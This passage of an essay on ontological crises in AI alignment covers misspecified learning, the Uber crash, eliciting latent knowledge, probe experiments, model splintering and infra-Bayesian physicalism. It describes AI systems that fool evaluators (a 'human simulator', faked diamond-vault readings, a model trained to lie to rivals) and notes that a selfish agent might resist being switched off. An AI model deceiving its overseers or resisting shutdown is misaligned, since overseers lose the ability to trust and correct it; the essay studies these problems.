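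The agent has no obvious reason to be suspicious, because it has seen exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, as it would expect. If the coin is fair, this exact sequence was extremely improbable, but every other sequence of that length was equally improbable. Counting the switches between heads and tails would expose the error, since there were 999 and a fair coin gives 499.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. But only someone who thinks of alternation has a reason to count them.

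A rival who knows the pattern could exploit this mistake by selling the agent tickets that pay 1 if the next toss is heads. The rival would charge 0.45 per ticket and offer them only when the next toss will be tails. The agent expects to gain 0.05 on each ticket but loses 0.45 every time. After a hundred losses it will blame very bad luck and still want the next ticket, because half of all the tosses are still heads.

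Berk also showed that an agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 60% and a 40% chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. After 516 heads and 484 tails, an unremarkable result, the agent favours 60% by more than 400,000 to 1. A later run of tails can make it just as sure of 40%, and it can keep swinging between the two for ever.

An agent's choices may also affect which false conclusion it reaches. If it looked only at every other toss of the alternating coin, it could see 500 heads in a row and conclude that the coin never lands tails. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, the economists Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) analyse agents who act on a possibly misspecified model and learn from the consequences. They note that such an agent's actions sometimes never settle down.

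### Checking a model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that the remedy has to come from outside the agent's reasoning. Their "Bayesian agent" is a fiction that is certain one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The statistician who uses the agent knows that none of them is, and has to supervise it much as an employer supervises an employee whose interests differ from the firm's.

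Their method is to fit the model, use it to simulate many sets of artificial data, and see whether the real data look like the simulations. The statistician picks some summary of the data, T, and calculates

$$p = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\big)$$

where y is the real data and y^rep a simulated set. For the coin, if T is the number of heads, p is close to one half and nothing seems wrong. If T is the number of switches, no simulation can have more than 999, and practically none comes near it.

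Gelman used such checks in his own research on American elections. He and his co-workers began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state, but graphs showed that it did not fit. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In a study of redrawn electoral districts, a graph showed that redrawing reduced partisan bias instead of helping either party. The usual model had missed this main result. The researchers could see from the graph that the model was wrong before they had a replacement for it.

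A more orthodox Bayesian would tell the agent to add the missing hypothesis. This works well when somebody can name it. If the agent had given a probability of one in a billion to the idea that each toss depends on the one before, with every strength of dependence equally likely, it would have favoured that idea after 34 tosses. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every model worth considering. However many models they think of, they find others they had overlooked and cannot dismiss.

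Gelman and Shalizi's method is limited because a check tests only the summary someone chose. They borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of "severity", that passing a test is good evidence only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong in the relevant way. Counting heads in a series of coin tosses doesn't test for alternation, because a perfectly alternating sequence always passes. But to see this, one needs some idea of the error to look for. Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to single numbers, which helps a little, since anyone who printed the tosses in order would see the pattern at once without having planned to look for it. However, people are good at spotting alternation, and an error in a model with thousands of variables may not produce a visible pattern.

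### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's classifications of her in the last six seconds:

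| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
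| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The category largely determined the prediction. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Each time it changed the category, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it lost track of her steady movement across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even that might not have been enough, because the software was not designed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It assigned them no expected destination, and could predict a crossing only by tracking the person's movement while their classification stayed the same.

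When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph. The car had been 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on braking. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

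The software's categories were only one factor in the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and criticised the company for switching off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

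The crash shows that a working system can misclassify something for several seconds, make a definite prediction from each wrong category, and register no fault. It does not illustrate Berk's theorem, because the software's classifications were not becoming more certain. They kept changing, a sign that none of them fitted, but nobody had designed the software to treat this as a warning.

The crash is weak evidence about more advanced agents. The car could use only the categories that Uber's engineers had given it, whereas an agent able to form new concepts might have invented "person pushing a bicycle". After the crash, the engineers could also compare the categories in the software's records with what the cameras showed and repair the design, but the designers of a more powerful system may not get that chance.

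### Eliciting latent knowledge

An evaluator may be unable to read a learned model in this way. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. If one ends with a thief leaving a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the diamond will still look safe in the video.

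To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers only in simple cases that they fully understand. Two very different reporters would give all of those answers correctly:

- **The direct translator** finds the facts in the AI's model and restates them in human terms.
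- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

They disagree only when people are fooled, which is when the answer matters most. If people made even a few mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would fit those answers better, because it would copy the mistakes.

The translator's task is hard because the person's model and the AI's model may have different categories. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The AI might record what is at each point in space, so the translator would have to search the points for the diamond and work out which human description applies. In its announcement of the report, ARC calls learning to map between the two models the core difficulty, and relates it to ontology identification.

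One proposal is to favour simple reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the two ontologies move further apart, and eventually the simulator is simpler. Another proposal is to favour reporters that use the early stages of the AI's calculation, before it has predicted what the camera will show. A thief defeats this by tampering with the camera before deciding whether to steal, because what people will believe is then settled before what will happen to the diamond.

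Christiano and colleagues estimate that mismatched categories account for roughly 5% to 50% of the problem's remaining difficulty. They doubt that an AI will model the world using some new physics instead of everyday objects, and worry more about messy internal methods that match no human concept at any level.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved part of the argument as a theorem. Suppose the evaluators' feedback is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluators' verdict instead of reporting its own belief. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will do this.

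The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that an agent is honest. It does not show that dishonest agents are likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine the network's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the evaluators share the same list of variables. This makes the result stronger in one way, because the problem arises even without a mismatch, but it leaves out the harder case. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned something with no counterpart in the agent's model. A chemist who knows about oxygen would have the same difficulty if asked how much phlogiston is in a jar.

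### Experiments

Researchers began testing these ideas on language models soon after the report appeared. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) wrote thousands of short programs in which a robber might remove a "Diamond" from a "Vault" and fake the readings that should reveal the theft. They trained models to predict the readings, then tried to get them to detect the theft using correct answers only from simple programs. On this task and two of three others, some methods beat simple baselines but did not match a model trained on the true answers. No method helped much on the fourth task, which was to judge whether computer code was correct.

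Many later experiments use a probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity to extract a fact. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. The best probe recovered 89% of the performance lost on those questions. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

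These results are encouraging for detecting concealment. But the researchers always knew what kind of thing they were looking for, and the models had learned the same words and categories from human text. None of the experiments tests what happens when the evaluator lacks the right category.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) came closer. Its method labels examples without human help by searching for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model. The researchers invented an evaluator who likes poems about the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The model had the concept of the sun, but nothing connected that concept to this evaluator's idea of a good poem.

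A more realistic danger is that a method finds a different category from the one the evaluator meant. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods picked up political leaning instead, because it was more prominent in the model. Combining methods helped only partly, and none was reliable. The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct answers. On questions that no human can answer, an evaluator would receive a list of statements confidently labelled true or false, with no correct answers to check it against.

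Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe can completely mislead someone who has tested it. In his game, a language model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and is meant to tell an ally the true number and a rival the opposite. He trained one model until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted two kinds of probe to detect the true number. The probes' score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of cases correctly, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it always ranks them the wrong way round.

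| Cases used to fit the probe | AUROC when the model is talking to rivals |
|---|---|
| Allies only | 0.006 |
| Allies and rivals | 1.000 |

The true number and the answer the game calls for are always the same with allies and opposite with rivals, so in conversations with allies the label "truth" could have meant either. The second probe found that the model still represented the truth, though the near-zero score might have suggested otherwise. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

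As with Newton's "mass", the ambiguity never appears in the cases at hand. Jayabahu states that the experiment is limited because the second probe had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt gave the secret number, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. The cure is also difficult to use because it needs correctly labelled cases in which the truth and the expected answer differ, and people cannot label those cases in the SmartVault.

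A newer approach trains a system to describe a network's internal activity in ordinary language. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) tested, in two language models, whether monitors could tell true descriptions from false ones. Most of its tests used claims about what a conversation contained, which anyone can check by reading the conversation. The paper acknowledges that its labels "sidestep the ELK problem rather than solve it", because a transcript cannot show whether a description of the network's own processing is true. The researchers checked one claim about processing, that a hint had caused the model's answer, by running the model again without the hint. The same method would work for other possible causes, but only if someone already suspects them.

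### Would an advanced agent notice?

A natural reply is that a capable agent would notice when its categories fail, as scientists do. By about 1900 physicists knew of several results that Newtonian physics could not easily explain, including the orbit of Mercury and the way light knocks electrons out of metal. Gelman and Shalizi point out that it was clear something in Newtonian physics was wrong before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. An advanced agent could run the same sort of checks, and far more of them than people can. Its designers need not make it learn by conditionalisation alone.

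This is a good reply to the coin example, because an agent that tried thousands of summaries of the data would soon find the switches. It is also a fair criticism of arguments that rely on agents such as AIXI-atomic, whose designers gave them no way to abandon a failing ontology.

But noticing an anomaly does not tell an agent what is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's theory, inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Some then explained Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, but there was no such planet, and the theory of gravity was at fault. Kuhn thought scientists usually set anomalies aside for a long time, and Quine argued that they can always protect a theory by blaming some other assumption. Gelman and Shalizi think this overstates the problem, since scientists can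 often test the other assumption separately. Astronomers looked for Vulcan, for example, and didn't find it. But the search took decades, and an agent may have to act sooner.

The reply also applies only to errors that spoil predictions. The jade buyer could have predicted the result of every test for jade and still paid too much, because her mistake was in how she valued it. Some mistakes, such as those about what a choice is, may be impossible to detect by observation. In the SmartVault, the AI has no prediction error to notice, because its predictions are right and the people watching the video are wrong. A more capable AI would make fewer mistakes there, but it could also find plans that fool people more thoroughly.

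How much to rely on an agent to notice errors in its categories depends on how much harm a late discovery would do. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that wrongly trusting a safety scheme for very powerful AI would be far worse than wrongly rejecting one, so researchers should choose their assumptions to avoid the first mistake. If trusting a scheme that fails does 1,000 units of harm and rejecting one that works does 10, they should trust a scheme only when its chance of failure is below about 1%. The argument depends on the outcome being either very good or catastrophic. Gelman's election map was different, because he could publish it, find a flaw in it and draw a better one.

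## Since 2020: preferences that need no basic level of description

De Blanc's agent and AIXI-atomic each assigned a utility to every complete state in its model of the world. When the model was wrong, those utilities were useless or made the agent pursue the wrong thing. Since 2020 several researchers have questioned the assumption behind both designs, that a goal must be written in terms of whatever the world is ultimately made of.

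### Demski's case against reductive utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) calls this assumption "reductive utility". On this view, a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, such as the position of every particle. Its utility function assigns each configuration a number that a computer could calculate from a description of the configuration. An agent that cares about beauty in a universe of quarks therefore needs a utility function that can detect beauty from a list of quarks, which is the problem of ontology identification again.

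Demski adds that requiring the utility function to be computable rules out some goals that seem reasonable. In his example, an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. A history is an endless string of digits, with 0 for each day before the push and 1 for the day of the push. Suppose a program could calculate the utility of any history, at least roughly. Given a string of nothing but zeros, it would have to print about −10 after reading a finite number of digits, say the first thousand. But it would print the same number for a history in which the agent first pushes the button on day 1,001, and that history is worth 10, so no such program can exist. Demski grants that a defender of reductive utility might be glad to exclude a goal that lets an agent put off the push every day.

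### Values for events

Demski prefers a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for it. Savage had separated states, outcomes and acts, and his theorem needs preferences over every possible act, meaning every assignment of outcomes to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leaves a walker with a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, and nobody could choose such an act.

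Jeffrey used only events, meaning things that may turn out to be true, such as "it rains" or "this stone is jade". The agent assigns each a probability and a value. A complete world would be an event so specific that it settled everything, but the agent doesn't need to have one in mind. Bolker's axioms even assume that every event can be divided further, so no such event exists. Quarks and tables then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience.

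The central rule of the theory is that the value of an event is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

On the reductive view, the agent starts with values for worlds and calculates the value of every event from them. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent has values for both the whole event and its parts. These values have to agree, but neither the whole's value nor the parts' values come first.

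The jade buyer's values don't. Nephrite at 4 and jadeite at 16, in proportions of 80 to 20, average 6.4, but she had valued jade at 10. If she trusts the proportions, she can restore agreement by changing any one of the three values:

| Value she changes | Jade | Nephrite | Jadeite | Stone on offer | At a price of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade | 6.4 | 4 | 16 | 4.48 | Decline |
| Nephrite | 10 | 8.5 | 16 | 7 | Buy |
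| Jadeite | 10 | 4 | 34 | 7 | Buy |

The rule shows her that something is wrong, which none of the checks on her original table could do, but all three repairs satisfy it equally well. To choose, she has to ask what each number was based on. If she arrived at 10 by picturing the jadeite in a museum case, the 10 should go. If she has owned dozens of jade stones of both kinds and been about that pleased with them on average, the 10 is better founded than a value she has just made up for nephrite. (Colthurst's prior over utilities would not have raised the question, because he always held the old value fixed.)

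The theory also shows where de Blanc's method went wrong on jade. For a new state s and old states o, the averaging rule gives

$$V(s) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s)\,V(o \text{ and } s)$$

This is de Blanc's formula with the probabilities in place of φ, except that de Blanc used the old value of o where Jeffrey uses the value of o and s together. De Blanc in effect assumed that an old state is worth the same whichever new state it comes with. Without that assumption, "jade and jadeite" can be worth 16.

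A category that is dropped altogether is harder to handle. Once a chemist is certain that phlogiston does not exist, "the wood loses phlogiston" has probability zero, and the averaging formula divides zero by zero. The theory then assigns no value to the event and doesn't specify what the chemist should want instead. An agent that learned its new model from data would also have to work out how the new events overlap with the old ones.

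### Kosoy's objections

Jeffrey's theory gives Demski an answer to the button problem because the agent never has to evaluate an endless history. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 of pushing the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pushing it. Its expected value is then 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push falls to 1/3 and its expected value to about −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. Pushing the button now is worth 10, so the agent pushes it immediately.

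Vanessa Kosoy, an AI theorist with a rival solution, reviewed Demski's argument and called it weak. She agreed that the ontology problem was real and that it seems more natural to state preferences about high-level things such as human welfare. But she thought Jeffrey's theory offered only a hint of a solution, because Demski had not specified the language in which an agent forms events or how the agent should change the values of those events after an observation.

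She also doubted that the theory makes uncomputable goals manageable. In her counterexample, someone picks a random computer program at the start, and if the program finishes after n steps, the button is pressed on day n. An agent can calculate the probability that the button is pressed by any given day, but the probability that it is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate. The agent therefore cannot calculate what its situation is worth.

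Demski had hoped to fill these gaps with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with a set of bets. He conceded that if delay had some benefit, such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while always expecting to push it soon. In a later comment he explained that he had combined three separate points: agents can have beliefs without complete worlds, they can have values without complete worlds, and uncomputable utilities then look less strange. Kosoy's counterexample weakens only the third point. Her complaint about the missing language and update rule applies to the other two, and it matters more for an agent whose concepts are changing.

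### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, who had ranked the dangers of ontological crises in 2011, returned to the subject in 2020 with the idea of "model splintering". A model splinters when it changes so that the concepts behind a goal no longer apply or no longer have one clear meaning. He thought designers should study the step from one imperfect model to the next, because people manage such steps all the time without knowing what the final model would be. He did not try to find an ontology in which splintering never happens.

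In his formal version, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments in which it works, and probabilities that connect the features. A better model covers all the old environments, perhaps in more detail, and a map q takes each detailed environment e back to the old one it falls under. A new reward function R* is an acceptable successor to the old function R if they agree on everything the old model covered:

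$$R^{*}(e) = R(q(e))$$

The reward splinters when several natural successors pass this test but disagree about new cases. One of Armstrong's examples, taken from Yudkowsky, is a machine that sorts red, smooth cubes from blue, furry eggs. In training, a reward of 1 for each red object is the same as a reward of 1 for each smooth object or each cube. But a new object that is a red, furry cube scores 1 if the reward is for redness, 0 if it is for smoothness, and two thirds if it averages colour, texture and shape.

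The definition depends on the word "natural" because the rule "count red objects, except for this one" also fits all the training data. Without some restriction on such rules, every new object would splinter every reward. Armstrong excludes them by requiring successors to be simple, and admits that this part of his definition is loose.

Armstrong proposes that an agent should become cautious when its reward splinters, or ask people which successor they meant. AIXI could not do this, because it would treat a move from classical to quantum physics like any other shift of probability among programs. Armstrong also proposes that the agent return to its original training data each time it checks for splintering. Otherwise, an agent that settled on redness when it could see only colour would keep counting red objects after it learned to see shapes, without noticing that "cube" had fitted the data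 equally well. Repeated translation caused a similar problem in de Blanc's corridor.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the skill that such an agent needs as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that some concepts have one successor and others have several. "Temperature", for example, has one successor in physics and another in the study of how people feel hot and cold. He thinks the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women successfully extended a moral concept, although it went well beyond what the writers had intended.

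Armstrong discovered while working on image recognition that the number of possible successors to a category depends on what the agent sees next. Suppose a program learns to label pictures of one digit above another, and every picture shows either two 0s or two 1s. The program could rely on hundreds of features, because any curve of either digit would do, but people notice only two, the top digit and the bottom digit. From pictures of a 0 above a 1, even unlabeled ones, the program can learn that the two digits can differ, and therefore which features are worth considering.

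Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that no one has proved the task either possible or impossible. His formal framework is so general that he can easily construct toy cases where extension succeeds or fails. Suppose designers train an AI on videos of happy people. The goal "make more such videos" fits the training best, but he believes that "make actual people happy" will be among the next simplest candidates for an AI with a good model of the world. If that is right, designers could identify human happiness by pointing at examples. He has not proved this and regards it mainly as a question for experiments.

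### The CoinRun experiment

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran the main published test in *CoinRun*, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. They trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

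Their own agent, ACE (for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), had the same kind of training. It then explored 50 of the new levels without reward, compared what it saw with its training data and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person chose between the candidates after looking at one typical picture of success for each, and the agent then practised with the chosen goal.

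| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row is the baseline, because an agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident. The ordinary agent beat it by only 3.63 points, and the researchers saw that agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. ACE with one human choice beat the baseline by 16.20 points but still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

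The new levels contained no rewards, so ACE had no data there that could show which of its candidate goals was right. In the experiment, a person chose the goal, and Armstrong and colleagues left it to later work to have the agent choose for itself. Fortune (2023) overstated the agent's role by describing ACE as testing its candidate goals against the new data until it found one that fitted.

The prudent agent did well partly because the two goals are compatible. A character can pick up the coin and then keep going right. Averaging would help an agent less if it had to choose between making diamond and making zirconia. ACE is also proprietary, which makes it hard for others to examine, and the paper tests it in a single game.

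There is a more basic reason for caution in applying the CoinRun result to ontological crises. One reader of Armstrong's 2020 proposal objected that it mixed two problems, unfamiliar cases and changes in the model itself. A program that has seen only black cats and white dogs will be confused by a white cat, although its model has not changed. Armstrong replied that the remedies may be the same, and in the interview he puts a car in a new colour and a revolution in physics at opposite ends of one scale. CoinRun is close to the car end, because the coin was on the screen from the start and the agent only had to find out which familiar thing its goal was about. Nobody has yet reported a comparable test in which the object of the goal turns out to be two things or not to exist.

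### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy's own proposal, published with Alex Appel in 2021, keeps the utility function but changes what it applies to. It builds on her theory of infra-Bayesianism. She explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the theory is meant to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses, the situation in which Berk's agents became confident of falsehoods.

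An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent doesn't consider any distribution in the set more likely than another, and it chooses the option with the best worst case. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, an agent facing the alternating coin could adopt the hypothesis that every second toss is heads and the others might be anything. It would pay 0.45 for a ticket on one of the tosses it understands, but it would refuse the rival's ticket on any other toss, because in the worst case it would lose its 0.45. Researchers have since built a small infra-Bayesian learner for simple one-step problems. When some probabilities were unknowable, its worst-case losses relative to the best policy were lower than those of ordinary learners.

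Physicalism, in Kosoy's sense, adds the idea that what matters about a universe is which computations it runs. Her construction starts with a list of programs and all the combinations of results they might have. For example, 7 × 9 is 63 in one combination and 42 in another, and the agent may not know which is correct. Each hypothesis then links these results to physical states, and the kind of state can differ completely between hypotheses, such as atoms in one and quantum fields in another.

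The main step, called the bridge transform, works out which programs a physical universe is running. Suppose a program prints 0 or 1, and a lamp is on only if it prints 1. If the lamp is on, the only result consistent with the physical facts is 1, so the universe has run the program. If the lamp would be on in either case, and nothing else depends on the program, both results are consistent with the facts, so the universe need not have run it. Likewise, if nobody had ever entered 7 × 9 in a calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid, and nothing else depended on the answer, nothing in the universe would have computed it.

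Finally, the agent discards the physical description. Its utility takes the form

$$U(\gamma, \alpha), \qquad \gamma \in \alpha$$

where γ is the true combination of results and α is the set of combinations consistent with the physical facts. The smaller α is, the more the universe has computed. No atoms or fields appear in the formula, so a discovery in physics can change what the agent believes about α without leaving its goal undefined.

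This needs infra-Bayesian hypotheses, because with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform implies that nearly every program is always running. An agent can meaningfully ask whether the universe depends on a program's result only if it leaves that result open, without assigning it any probability.

Kosoy's theory still has a basic level, made up of computations, which she expects to stay the same when physics changes. To value diamonds, the agent needs a theory that defines "diamond", and its utility depends on whether the universe runs that theory's calculations for a history that contains diamonds. Kosoy and Appel say that designers could use everyday chemistry or quantum mechanics, and that neither is the single right choice. The two might agree in the real universe and differ in others, so the designers still have to decide what they mean by "diamond", as the jade buyer did with "jade".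 Approximate theories raise another difficulty, because it is unclear whether a quantum universe runs the exact calculations of a chemistry that it only roughly obeys. Kosoy and Appel leave theories that involve chance as an open problem.

### Preferences the theory could not express

The 2021 version could represent only agents for whom running more computations is never worse, a serious restriction that Kosoy and Appel pointed out themselves. They called this requirement the monotonicity principle.

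It follows from the way the original bridge transform treats programs that nothing depends on. The transform permits the conclusion that such a program is not running, but it always permits the opposite conclusion too. Suppose a program would simulate a person in agony, and an agent assigns a utility of 0 to a universe that runs it and 1 to a universe that does not. If the agent starts the program, it gets 0. If it leaves the computer off, the theory does not rule out that the program is running anyway, so the worst case is also 0. Since the agent judges options by their worst case, it has no reason to leave the computer off. An agent that wants a program to run does not have this problem, because it can guarantee that result by starting the program.

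For an agent of this kind, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and creating a separate world full of misery can never make things worse. A selfish agent of this kind would regard its own death as the worst outcome, so it might not let anyone switch it off. Under the loss function that Kosoy and Appel suggested for selfish agents, an agent with several copies counts only the best-off copy.

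Most people think that some lives and some worlds would be worse than nothing, so the restriction excludes ordinary human values. Kosoy and Appel considered several replies, including that people are not perfect physicalists and that everyone should accept the odd consequences. About a year later, Kosoy still called this the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

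Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a new bridge transform. Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The transform starts from the conclusions in which α is as large as the physical facts allow, so a program that nothing depends on counts as not running. In the example, leaving the computer off now guarantees a utility of 1, and the agent leaves it off.

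Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 and set it aside. They noted that it breaks a useful property of the original transform, that making a hypothesis more specific never adds possibilities, and they expected this to harm an agent's ability to learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* confirms that the property fails. Suppose a program's result could be 0 or 1 and nothing physical depends on it. The new transform implies that the program is not running. If the hypothesis is made more specific so that it allows only the result 1, the new transform implies that the program is running, although the physical state is the same. Ogren does not show whether this harms learning, because no learning theory for physicalist agents exists yet. He considers the lack of such a theory the biggest remaining gap in the approach. Without one, there is no proof that such an agent would ever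 find out which computations its universe runs.

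## Since 2020: which concepts survive a change of model

Kosoy built her theory on computations because she expected them to stay the same when the model of physics changes. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has asked whether more familiar concepts, such as trees and temperature, might also survive a change of model. His question came from a puzzle about human values.

### The pointers problem

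A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain observations. A person's eyes register light, and the tree she infers from it is a latent variable in her model of the world. As Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem*, people's values are mostly about latent variables. They care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, and about how these things really are. Someone who hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily wants this to be true, even if she never finds out.

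An AI that aimed only to satisfy people's own estimates could therefore go badly wrong. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI asks people to rank several possible worlds from pictures. They rank a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but they miss a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that they want genocides kept out of the news.

But the AI can't always use the real quantity in place of a person's estimate of it. Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts. Her model includes this quantity, but a more accurate model has nothing that corresponds to it. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses her model, but if it uses its own, her values may have nothing to apply to. It can't resolve this by watching what she does, because her choices depend only on her estimates. Nor can it learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people she cannot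 affect.

The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what it means for them to correspond. ARC's translator in the SmartVault would have to solve a version of it. Wentworth thinks some latent variables have counterparts. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern, so examining one tells an observer something about the others. Even an alien with a completely different model could find that pattern useful.

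### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's research plan, discussed in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), relies on the hypothesis that many kinds of mind in the same environment will settle on roughly the same concepts. If they do, a goal stated in those concepts should survive a change of model. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in this field.

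Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give some everyday evidence for the hypothesis. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts people can recognise. But Quine had argued that models can fit all the same observations and still differ internally, so Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee a match.

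### Mediation and redundancy

In their theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. For example, in a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, X₁ could be the exact state of the molecules in a small region at the left end, and X₂ the exact state of those in a small region at the right end. The two are related, because fast molecules on the left make fast molecules on the right more likely.

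A latent variable Λ **mediates** between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for the whole of this relation. Once someone knows Λ, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

A variable R is **redundant** if each piece of data is enough to work it out, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

$$R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A **natural latent** is both a mediator and redundant. Temperature is one, at least approximately. It is redundant because a thermometer at either end of an object gives the same reading, and it is a mediator because, once the temperature is known, the details of the molecules at one end give no further information about those at the other.

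| Latent variable | Mediates | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Complete state of the left region | Yes | No |
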